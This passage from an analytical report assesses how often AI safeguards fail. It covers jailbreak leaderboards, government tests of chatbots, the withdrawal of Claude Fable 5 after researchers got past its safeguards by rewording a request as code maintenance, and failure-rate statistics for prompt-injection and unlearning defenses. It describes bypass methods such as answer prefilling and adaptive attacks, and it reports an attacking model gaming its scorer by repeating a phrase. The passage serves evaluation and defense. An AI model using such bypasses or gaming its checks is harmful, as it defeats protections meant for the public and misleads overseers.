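The more important gap is that Timm and colleagues fixed all 1,500 combinations in advance. They left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were poorly defended, but much weaker evidence that the other two models were well defended.

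Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, said that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has some merit. FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and detailed, but not whether they were correct or would help someone cause harm. Its outside experts also disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, which could have legitimate uses. But differences in severity don't explain why two competitors' models resisted the same attacks on the same requests. The number of severe jailbreaks also might not be low, since a technique was counted only if it worked on three-quarters of the requests in an area.

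A later FAR.AI test shows that asking a model directly for harmful help can be a misleading way to measure its safeguards. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they began its answer with the same short text each time.

Human testers have also done better than FAR.AI's fixed attacks. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots refused at first, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that investigators needed less than half a day to get detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid.

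The GAO ran only four covert tests, across two scenarios, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The tests also predate the release of some models on the leaderboard, and planning an attack is a different task from answering dozens of technical questions. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the zeros for Claude and GPT as evidence of protection against a patient person.

### When effort is the measure, what counts as broken?

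AISI has found a working attack on every system it tested, but some systems took its experts about 40 times as long to break as others. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is still better than one that takes ten minutes.

Whether a jailbreak counts as breaking a safeguard depends on what the company claims. If it claims that no universal jailbreak exists, finding one is enough. If it claims that finding one takes a skilled attacker at least 20 hours, a jailbreak that took seven hours refutes the claim, but one that took 100 hours does not. A claim that doesn't state a level of effort is hard to test fairly, since enough work will probably defeat any system now in use.

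The original Constitutional Classifiers count as broken under the audit protocol, with some qualifications. Sharma and colleagues presented them as a defense against universal jailbreaks, but testers later found four techniques that got all eight forbidden questions answered. However, the answers needed only half the normal detail to count, and the testers attacked a different version from the prototype in the first bounty. They also needed an average of 53,000 queries to find each serious weakness, which most would-be attackers wouldn't attempt.

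Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against fixed attacks, so any claim that they stopped well-known jailbreaks would count as broken in the subject areas where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks. On this evidence, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can't count as having held, because that verdict requires an adaptive test. In addition to the protocol's other fields, an entry for a deployed safeguard should state the subject area and the attacker's skill and hours of work, as in "broken for biological misuse after seven hours by an expert" rather than just "broken".

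Once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects the public only while the technique stays private or if the company patches it quickly. Hours of testing provide little evidence of how quickly a company would notice.

FAR.AI argues that an attacker will probably try another model if one refuses, so making Fable 5 expensive to jailbreak prevents little harm if Grok 4.5 is cheaper to jailbreak and gives equally useful answers. Strong safeguards help most when the protected model can do something that others can't. AISI expects that lead to be temporary, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, but the delay gives governments and companies time to prepare other protections.

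## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards. Amazon researchers then reported a way past them, and on June 12 a US government order led the company to withdraw the model. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. The parties still disagree about whether the safeguards failed.

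### The evidence before release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and only vetted partners could use it, mainly to find and fix flaws in important software. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered the underlying model the world's best at cybersecurity, and only these safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

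Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that outsiders in a bug bounty had attacked the safeguards for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic later put the total testing time at thousands of hours, including tests by the US and UK governments.

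The announcement also said that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, describes this result more strongly. It says that, according to Anthropic's own safety report on the model, AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic could still say nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because it defines one as letting a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. But anyone who read only that claim would have underestimated how close AISI had come.

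Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive to find, so that it could detect and stop attackers before they found one.

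### From the Amazon report to the order

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired the flaws when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate weaknesses. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, with some work by hand.

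Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the next 24 hours. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat.

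The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user that night.

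Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks the government's real aim was to stop Americans from using the models too. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that officials had used export controls to do this.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first because the government trusted those users, whereas Fable 5 had to be safe no matter who used it. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

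### The case for withdrawing the model

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might reach the cyberattack abilities of Mythos. According to Coinlive's summary of his post, he added that Anthropic itself had called Mythos a "cyber weapon" and so had a duty to fix the problem.

If the safeguards misjudged one reworded request, they might misjudge others that drew on the model's stronger abilities, and nobody could find out in a day how far the method would go. AISI's early success made this worry more reasonable. The argument doesn't depend on how dangerous Amazon's examples were, and it also explains why officials didn't restrict weaker models that could do the same work. An official told Axios that those models didn't reach the level Mythos had set.

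In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick described officials' more specific fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials also objected to how the company had responded. Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the government had then issued the order reluctantly. Other officials called the order a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the order, denies in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was a jailbreak but agrees that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

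### The case against the order

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its June 12 statement, the company described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company reports that at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

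If so, attackers gained nothing from the technique that they couldn't get elsewhere. But these comparisons cover only the examples in Amazon's report, so they don't show whether a similar rewording could have reached the stronger abilities. Anthropic says this technique exposed none of them. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it worked with the government and Amazon on the review.

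Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and also criticized the order. She thought the technique was easy to use but drew out exactly the help people need to defend their software. She believed Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. Their argument that the order hurt defenders was stronger. Stokel-Walker gives the example of Mozilla, which used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in one version of Firefox. This argument is more persuasive for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because Fable 5's classifiers already blocked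 much security work.

Anthropic objected more broadly that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, since every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. AISI has broken every system it tested, which supports the claim about safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office also raised concerns about the process and its transparency.

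Some people suspected a political motive because Anthropic had clashed with the administration before. Sacks denied any connection, according to *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

### The repair and its false alarms

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

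Fable 5 already had what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a disguised attack has to look very innocent to get through. At launch, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, counting both correct blocks and false alarms.

A classifier's false alarms can outnumber the attacks it stops, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million coding requests are malicious. If a stricter classifier catches 99% of them instead of 95%, it stops four more attacks. If its false-alarm rate also rises from 1% to 2%, it blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests. The stricter classifier may still be worthwhile if one of those four attacks could shut down a hospital, but not if all four attackers could get the same help from another model.

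Attackers could probably still get help finding vulnerabilities, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which identified the same ones in Anthropic's own tests. The new classifier may therefore have done more to satisfy the government than to hinder attackers.

The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, not adaptive attacks. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment of the old safeguards makes it harder to argue that a serious technical failure had justified the order. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the repaired model, but it used only fixed attacks.

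Anthropic soon loosened some of its restrictions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, states that all users may use the new model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is much of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The new model also produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for other security work because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

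### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. When the model returned, Anthropic proposed a scale for scoring cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column of the table below applies the criteria to the published accounts of Amazon's technique.

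| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output helps even experts do more than existing tools allow | None, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many kinds of target or task | Worked on several flaws, but its full range is unclear |
| Ease of weaponization | A person who knows the technique can quickly turn it into an attack | Easy to prompt, but the researchers did some work by hand |
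| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to guess | High, especially after the news coverage |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can then raise the level but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that the company can't fix the problem quickly, which is how Moussouris described this one.

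But if a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is level 0. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would be level 0 no matter how easy it was to find and use. An official who thought the technique might reach Mythos's stronger abilities would score its capability gain above zero and could end up with a much higher level. The scale can't settle this disagreement about capability gain without more testing.

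The capability score also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The score makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it doesn't show whether a safeguard works. A jailbreak that got past a safeguard every time would still score zero if another company's model gave the same help freely.

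CNAS had proposed a similar scale a few days earlier, based on how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the results are, how far the technique has spread, and whether it works only in single replies or also in long agent tasks. The bigger difference is that CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce the attack and judge its severity. Gleave and his co-authors give a reason for this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, where they write that companies have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks researchers report to them, and often dispute their severity.

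Anthropic published its draft in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). In late November Anthropic still called it an "early draft" on its page, and no other developer appears to have adopted it by December 2026. Anthropic itself uses similar language in its report on Fable 5.1, where it says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This may be weaker than the earlier claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since a universal jailbreak that took experts months to discover might score below critical.

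### Reversal, patch or dispute over thresholds?

The episode doesn't meet the definition of a reversal, though it resembles one because a widely used product became unavailable after the government judged its safeguards inadequate. Anthropic withdrew the model to comply with an order that it disputed, and the safeguards returned with it. Nobody showed that they added little, and 0DIN's counts of working jailbreaks suggest that they helped.

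A narrow failure followed by a patch fits the technical evidence better. Anthropic had claimed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and had warned that narrower ones would exist. Amazon's result is consistent with both statements, but it was still a failure, because Fable 5 wrote an exploit that it should have blocked under Anthropic's published rules. "Held" would be too generous after AISI's result, but an auditor can't choose between "broken" and "weakened" because Anthropic's accounts give no success rate for the technique.

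The withdrawal is best explained by a disagreement over how serious a bypass of the safeguards had to be to justify a pause. Officials thought any bypass justified one until someone knew how far it went, while Anthropic thought a pause was justified only if the bypass gave access to new and dangerous abilities. A drug regulator may likewise suspend a medicine after a few worrying reports, before anyone knows whether it caused the harm, because of how much risk the regulator is willing to accept.

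An audit should therefore not count Fable 5 toward the share of defenses that were reversed. It could fairly list the original safeguards as "bypassed for routine vulnerability finding within three days of release, with no known access to stronger abilities". It should list the repaired version separately, as untested.

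## How often defenses fail, and how far the counts can be trusted

The table below gathers the verdicts from the earlier sections. It separates different kinds of defense because an average over mislabeled pictures, hijacked agents and recovered facts would have no clear meaning.

| Study | Choice of defenses | Re-tested | Broken | Weakened | Held | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Image classifiers* | | | | | | |
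| Carlini and Wagner | Earliest papers on detecting altered pictures | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Knows the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues | Nearly every defense of one kind at one conference | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Full access |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Picked to illustrate different ideas | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | Full access |
| *Language-model inputs* | | | | | | |
| Nasr and colleagues | Picked to cover many techniques | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Mostly sees replies and some scores |
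| Zhan's team | Common techniques | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Full access |
| *Revisiting JBShield* | One defense | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Full access |
| LaunchSafe | One defense, Progent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | One hand-written attack |
| *Unlearning* | | | | | | |
| Deeb and Roger; Łucki and colleagues | Well-known methods | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Can retrain the model or use its weights |
| *Deployed systems* | | | | | | |
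| AISI | Leading companies' systems | All it tested | All | 0 | 0 | Experts posing as users |
| Timm and colleagues | Four companies' models | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Fixed attacks |

Some of these verdicts need qualifying. In the unlearning row, the success rate is the share of lost accuracy that an attacker recovered. One of the five methods in that row, training on wrong answers, belongs to a class that Ren, Xing and colleagues' survey *SoK* describes as suppressing knowledge rather than removing it, so it may not have been meant to survive retraining. The AISI row is based on the assumption that each company claimed nobody could find a universal jailbreak. The two models that resisted Timm and colleagues' fixed attacks are counted as untested.

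The table leaves out Google's eight defenses because Google's attacker had a harder goal, so the success rates are difficult to compare. It leaves out the chatbot setups that Deep and colleagues tested because those setups had no published claims to check. Their attacker also extracted all three secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with each model's default safety settings on.

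### What twelve failures out of twelve can show

Suppose the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were a random sample of all published defenses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all twelve fail is p¹². A 95% confidence interval leaves out any rate so low that this result would have had less than a 2.5% chance, so the lower limit solves

p¹² = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.74

The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 63% for eight failures out of eight and 48% for five out of five.

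But the twelve weren't a random sample, and the formula has no way of correcting for that. Suppose researchers have published 100 defenses and re-tested only these twelve. Without an assumption about the other 88, all that is certain is

broken ÷ published ≤ true rate ≤ (broken + untested) ÷ published

which here allows anything from 12% to 100%. The gap between 74% and 12% is the price of not knowing how the twelve compare with the rest.

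### How many defenses are there?

Several surveys give a rough idea of how many defenses exist. Many are titled *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", a standard label for computer security surveys.

For another *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues searched the literature on jailbreak defenses up to August 2026, screened 88 candidates and kept 63 distinct defenses. In the re-tests covered here, adaptive attackers broke two published jailbreak defenses (RPO and Circuit Breakers) and weakened a third (JBShield). If all three are among the 63, the share that would break is between 3% and 98%, depending on how the others would fare. A thorough search for other re-tests would narrow that range, but probably not by much. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three earlier studies that compared jailbreak defenses, and each tested only seven or nine.

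The number of papers counted as prompt-injection defenses depends heavily on what a survey includes. An earlier search found 41. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, started from 1,634 records about agent security in general and kept 116 papers, only 18 of them about defenses. Chu required most older preprints to have at least 20 citations, and warns that the 18 don't represent what companies have deployed. Even if all ten of the prompt-injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were among the 41, that would show only that at least 24% of the 41 failed.

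The table of unlearning methods in Ren and colleagues' survey cites 54 papers, sorted into 20 types. The five methods in the combined table are a small part of that literature, although one of them, gradient ascent, is the basis for many other methods.

The best count of failed defenses is for image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues collected 211 defenses, and about thirty defenses are known to be ineffective. If all thirty were among the 211, that would show only that at least 14% fail. Outsiders may never have tried to break most of these defenses, even after a decade of well-known breaks.

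No survey seems to have counted how many language-model defenses faced an adaptive attack. The closest figure comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. In a third *SoK* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading conferences. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences, 55% at AI conferences). But they write that defenses are "almost never" tested against attackers who know how the defense works, so some of the 58% probably did little more than discuss the possibility. Any tests were also run by the defense's own creators, and for image classifiers such tests were weak evidence that a defense worked.

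### Moving the line between broken and weakened

PIGuard counts as broken because attacks got past it in 71% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the threshold for "broken" were 90% instead of 50%, PIGuard would count as weakened. The number of broken defenses in Nasr and colleagues would fall from twelve out of twelve to eleven, and the lower end of the confidence interval would fall from 74% to 62%.

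The choice of model matters even more. Nasr and colleagues ran seven of the defenses in their study on four models, and the table shows how many would count as broken under each rule.

| Model | Attack success with no added defense | Broken at 50% | Broken at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 96% | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
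| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

On GPT-5 Mini, a 90% rule would count no defense as broken. But attacks succeeded 75% of the time against PromptGuard, the same as with no defense, and 81% of the time against Protect AI, so those two classifiers added no protection. If we judge a defense only by the attack success rate, we credit it with the model's own resistance.

PIGuard's result on GPT-5 Mini was 49%, just under the 50% line. With only 80 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 60%, so the difference between "weakened" and "broken" here could easily be due to chance. The 71% result on Gemini has an interval of roughly 60% to 81%, which is clearly above the 50% line and below the higher one.

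### Which way the biases push

Researchers tend to attack defenses that look weak, which inflates the failure rate. Leaving out designs such as CaMeL, as Nasr and colleagues did, also inflates it. The effect of choosing famous defenses is less clear, since a defense may be famous for good early results or because it came from a leading laboratory.

A few defenses get most of the attention. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, two other teams had also broken StruQ, one of the twelve defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study. One of those teams succeeded up to 88% of the time against the older SecAlign on one benchmark but 46% on another, so how weak that defense looks depends on the benchmark. The seven systems in the same review that restrict agents from outside the model have had far less independent testing.

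The need for working code also affects which defenses researchers attack, since most of the 211 image defenses no longer ran. Researchers who maintain their code may test their defenses more carefully. If so, the defenses that still run would be better than average, and the measured failure rate would be too low.

An attack that doesn't work is hard to publish, because a reader can't tell whether the defense was strong or the attacker was unskilled. Suppose 20 teams each attack a different defense and 12 succeed. If all 12 successful attacks are published but only two of the eight failed ones are, the share of defenses broken is 86% (12 of 14) in the published papers but 60% (12 of 20) overall.

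Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that publishing favors attacks, because an attack paper needs to show only one failure, while a defense paper has to show that its method withstands many attacks. In the papers cited by 16 surveys, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. The gap was widest at security conferences, with 189 on attacks and 90 on defenses. These counts fit the argument, but they don't show how many failed attacks went unpublished. The gap could also exist because more people study attacks.

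Some successful attacks go unpublished too. Carlini and colleagues write that researchers typically don't regard breaking one defense as a contribution, so papers tend to break eight or more at once. A team that breaks a single obscure defense may never write it up. I expect this to matter less than the unpublished failed attacks, but nobody has measured either effect.

**Defenses that fail together.** The confidence interval treats twelve defenses as twelve separate pieces of evidence. They are fewer than that if one trick beats several similar designs. Statisticians adjust for this with

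effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of defenses, m is the average size of a family of similar ones, and ρ is how strongly results within a family go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Nasr and colleagues' twelve defenses fall into four families, so m is 3. If ρ were 0.5, the twelve would be worth about six independent defenses and the lower limit would drop from 74% to 54%. If ρ were 1, they would be worth four, and the limit would be 40%.

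Nobody knows the real value of ρ. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* comes closest to measuring it, but it tested whether defenses fail on the same requests, not whether they break overall. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small model and attacked each one separately. For each of the 21 pairs, they compared which harmful requests got through. No pair overlapped clearly more or less than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

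One defense in the same experiment was an exception to the many failures. Without safeguards, one attack succeeded 74% of the time, and five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference, but a separate classifier cut the rate to 3%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past that classifier 19% of the time, so how well the classifier works depends on the attack.

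The group studies overlap in the defenses they tested, so adding their counts would count some defenses more than once. They also share researchers. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three image studies in the combined table and the largest one on language models. The breaks are still real, but much of the evidence reflects what a few unusually skilled attackers can do.

Scoring errors can make the measured attack success rate too high or too low. Counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a success makes it too high, but as Rando and colleagues point out, a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the defense and be recorded as a failure. Automated attackers also learn to exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacking model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. They therefore checked their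 successes by hand.

A stronger attack won't expose every scoring error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what a guardrail reads during testing. The attack, prompts, guardrail and judge stayed the same, but the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text the tester put into one internal slot.

Together, the biases probably make the published failure rate higher than the rate for all defenses, but the size of the difference is much harder to estimate.

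### Measuring the time to a break

A simple failure rate also doesn't account for how long each defense has been open to attack. A defense published last month has had little time to fail. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call these cases censored, because they know the patients survived at least until the last observation but not what happened afterward.

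Here is an invented example with six defenses.

| Defense | Months observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Broken |
| B | 4 | Broken |
| C | 6 | Not yet broken |
| D | 9 | Broken |
| E | 12 | Not yet broken |
| F | 18 | Not yet broken |

Averaging only the broken ones gives a time to failure of five months, which is too short because it ignores the three defenses that lasted. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, recalculates the share surviving at each break:

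share surviving = product of (1 − breaks at that time ÷ defenses still under observation)

At two months, one of the six defenses breaks, leaving 5/6, or 83%, unbroken. At four months, one of the remaining five breaks, leaving 67%. C drops out of the calculation at six months without counting as a failure, so three defenses remain when D breaks at nine months. That leaves two-thirds of 67%, or 44%. The estimated share broken by nine months is therefore 56%, slightly more than the three out of six that a simple count gives.

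Censoring affects real results too. Nasr and colleagues stopped each search after 800 queries and calculated the median number of queries from only the scenarios where the search succeeded. For PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini, that median was 82, but the search succeeded in only 49% of scenarios, so the median over all scenarios must be more than 800.

The method relies on an assumption that rarely holds for published defenses, which is that somebody is trying to break them the whole time. A patient's disease doesn't wait for a researcher to take an interest. For a defense, a simple model is

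breaks per month = serious attempts per month × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose one defense faces a serious attempt to break it every two months, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. It will last 10 months on average. Another defense faces an attempt every 20 months, but the first attempt always succeeds. It will last 20 months and look twice as durable, although it is far weaker.

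It would be better to measure how long a defense lasts by the hours attackers spend on it, as AISI does, or by the number of queries they make, so that a defense nobody has attacked would have a count of zero.

### The best-supported answer for each group

For image classifiers, the best figure comes from Athalye and colleagues, who broke six of the nine defenses they tested from one conference (67%). They didn't test four other papers from that conference, so the share for the whole conference is between 46%, if none of the four would break, and 77%, if all would. With only nine tests, the 95% interval for similar defenses elsewhere is wide, at 30% to 93%.

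Defenses that rely on a language model to recognize or resist an attack failed against a strong adaptive attacker in nearly every published group re-test. The true failure rate for this kind of defense is probably well over half. I base that estimate on how varied the broken defenses were and how few queries many of the attacks needed, not on a sampling calculation. For restrictions enforced outside the model, one small test of Progent is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate.

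All five **unlearning** methods failed to remove most of the knowledge when the attacker could use or retrain the model's weights. This result may not hold for the newer repairs, which still count as untested.

For **deployed systems**, a yes-or-no failure rate would be close to 100%, so the hours a skilled attacker needs are more informative.

None of these defenses counts as reversed, but that isn't evidence that reversals are rare. Few of the defenses had documented use outside research, and hardly anyone has compared a working product with and without its defense to see whether the defense reduced real harm.

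### A sample that would give a real rate

An auditor could properly estimate the failure rate of jailbreak defenses by testing a random sample from a list like Mia and colleagues' 63. An estimate within about ten percentage points would require testing 39 of those 63, or 67 of the 211 image defenses. Drawing a fixed share from each family would ensure that the sample included unusual designs.

Every defense in the sample should be tested with the same attack budget, using both automated search and human attackers. The results need to be published whether or not the attacks succeed. A second team should also attack some of the defenses that weren't broken, to find out how often the first team missed a weakness.

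Defenses that won't run make the result less certain. Suppose the auditor samples 39 defenses, can test only 30, and breaks 24. The failure rate among those tested is 80%, but the rate for the whole sample could be from 62% to 85%. Paying someone to rebuild the nine untested defenses would probably improve the estimate more than attacking the other 30 for longer.

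## How much evidence should come before deployment

Strong attackers have broken most of the defenses they have tested, so a company that waits for an unbreakable defense will wait a very long time. It has to decide how much testing is enough, which depends on how it plans to use the defense and what happens if the defense fails.

### Publishing, adding and relying

Publishing a defense puts few people at risk and lets others attack it. The paper needs a testable claim and preferably working code. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, because its creators are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

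A company that adds a defense to a product it already runs needs to know whether the defense makes the product safer, how much it slows the product down, and how many false alarms it raises. If the product was acceptable before, an attack that breaks the defense only returns the product to that state, unless the company has since removed an older protection or given its agent more powers because it trusted the new one.

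Safeguards need the most evidence before deployment when the model would be too dangerous to release without them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call such safeguards "load bearing" in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Anthropic relied on safeguards of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5.

A defense can be good enough for one of these purposes but not another. The classifier PIGuard was worth publishing, even though attackers later broke it. Its value as an added layer is doubtful because it also blocked many ordinary tasks, and it is not enough on its own to protect an agent that can move money.

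### Four positions on how much to demand

Some developers release imperfect safeguards and repair them quickly. OpenAI describes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) how it starts with strict safeguards and improves them as it learns from real use. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards they tested came from this kind of repeated work, done over more than a year on systems that Anthropic had deployed since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025. A rule against deploying any breakable safeguard would probably have slowed that work.

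OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time before repairs and never succeeded after them.

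The 0% applies only to the attack that OpenAI had repaired. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before launch, and in every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Quick repair therefore works best when the company notices attacks early and the harm builds up slowly, and it can't help once a company has published a model's weights.

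The same tests also support requiring independent adaptive testing before release. AISI found those jailbreaks early enough that OpenAI could fix them before any member of the public used them. Defenders testing their own systems have repeatedly missed weaknesses that outsiders found soon afterward. But it is hard to decide what should count as passing. A rule that experts must find no jailbreaks would have blocked every system AISI has tested.

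Other researchers prefer guarantees by design, as in CaMeL, which uses ordinary software to limit what an agent can do. A guarantee doesn't weaken as attackers improve, so the company doesn't have to guess how skilled they are. But this approach requires a precise definition of the forbidden action. Software can block a payment to an unknown account, but nobody can write an equally exact rule against helping with a biological weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge also has legitimate uses. The nearest equivalent is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, and the evidence for that comes from small models.

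The fourth position is to demand more evidence as the possible harm grows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this view. If tests show that a model can't do anything dangerous, that may be enough to justify releasing it. Once the model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to show that its safeguards prevent misuse. I think this position is the most defensible, because it lets developers experiment with low-risk products on little evidence but requires much more for a model that could help kill people. Its weakness is that somebody has to estimate the harm in advance, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to estimate low.

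### Lessons from drug approval

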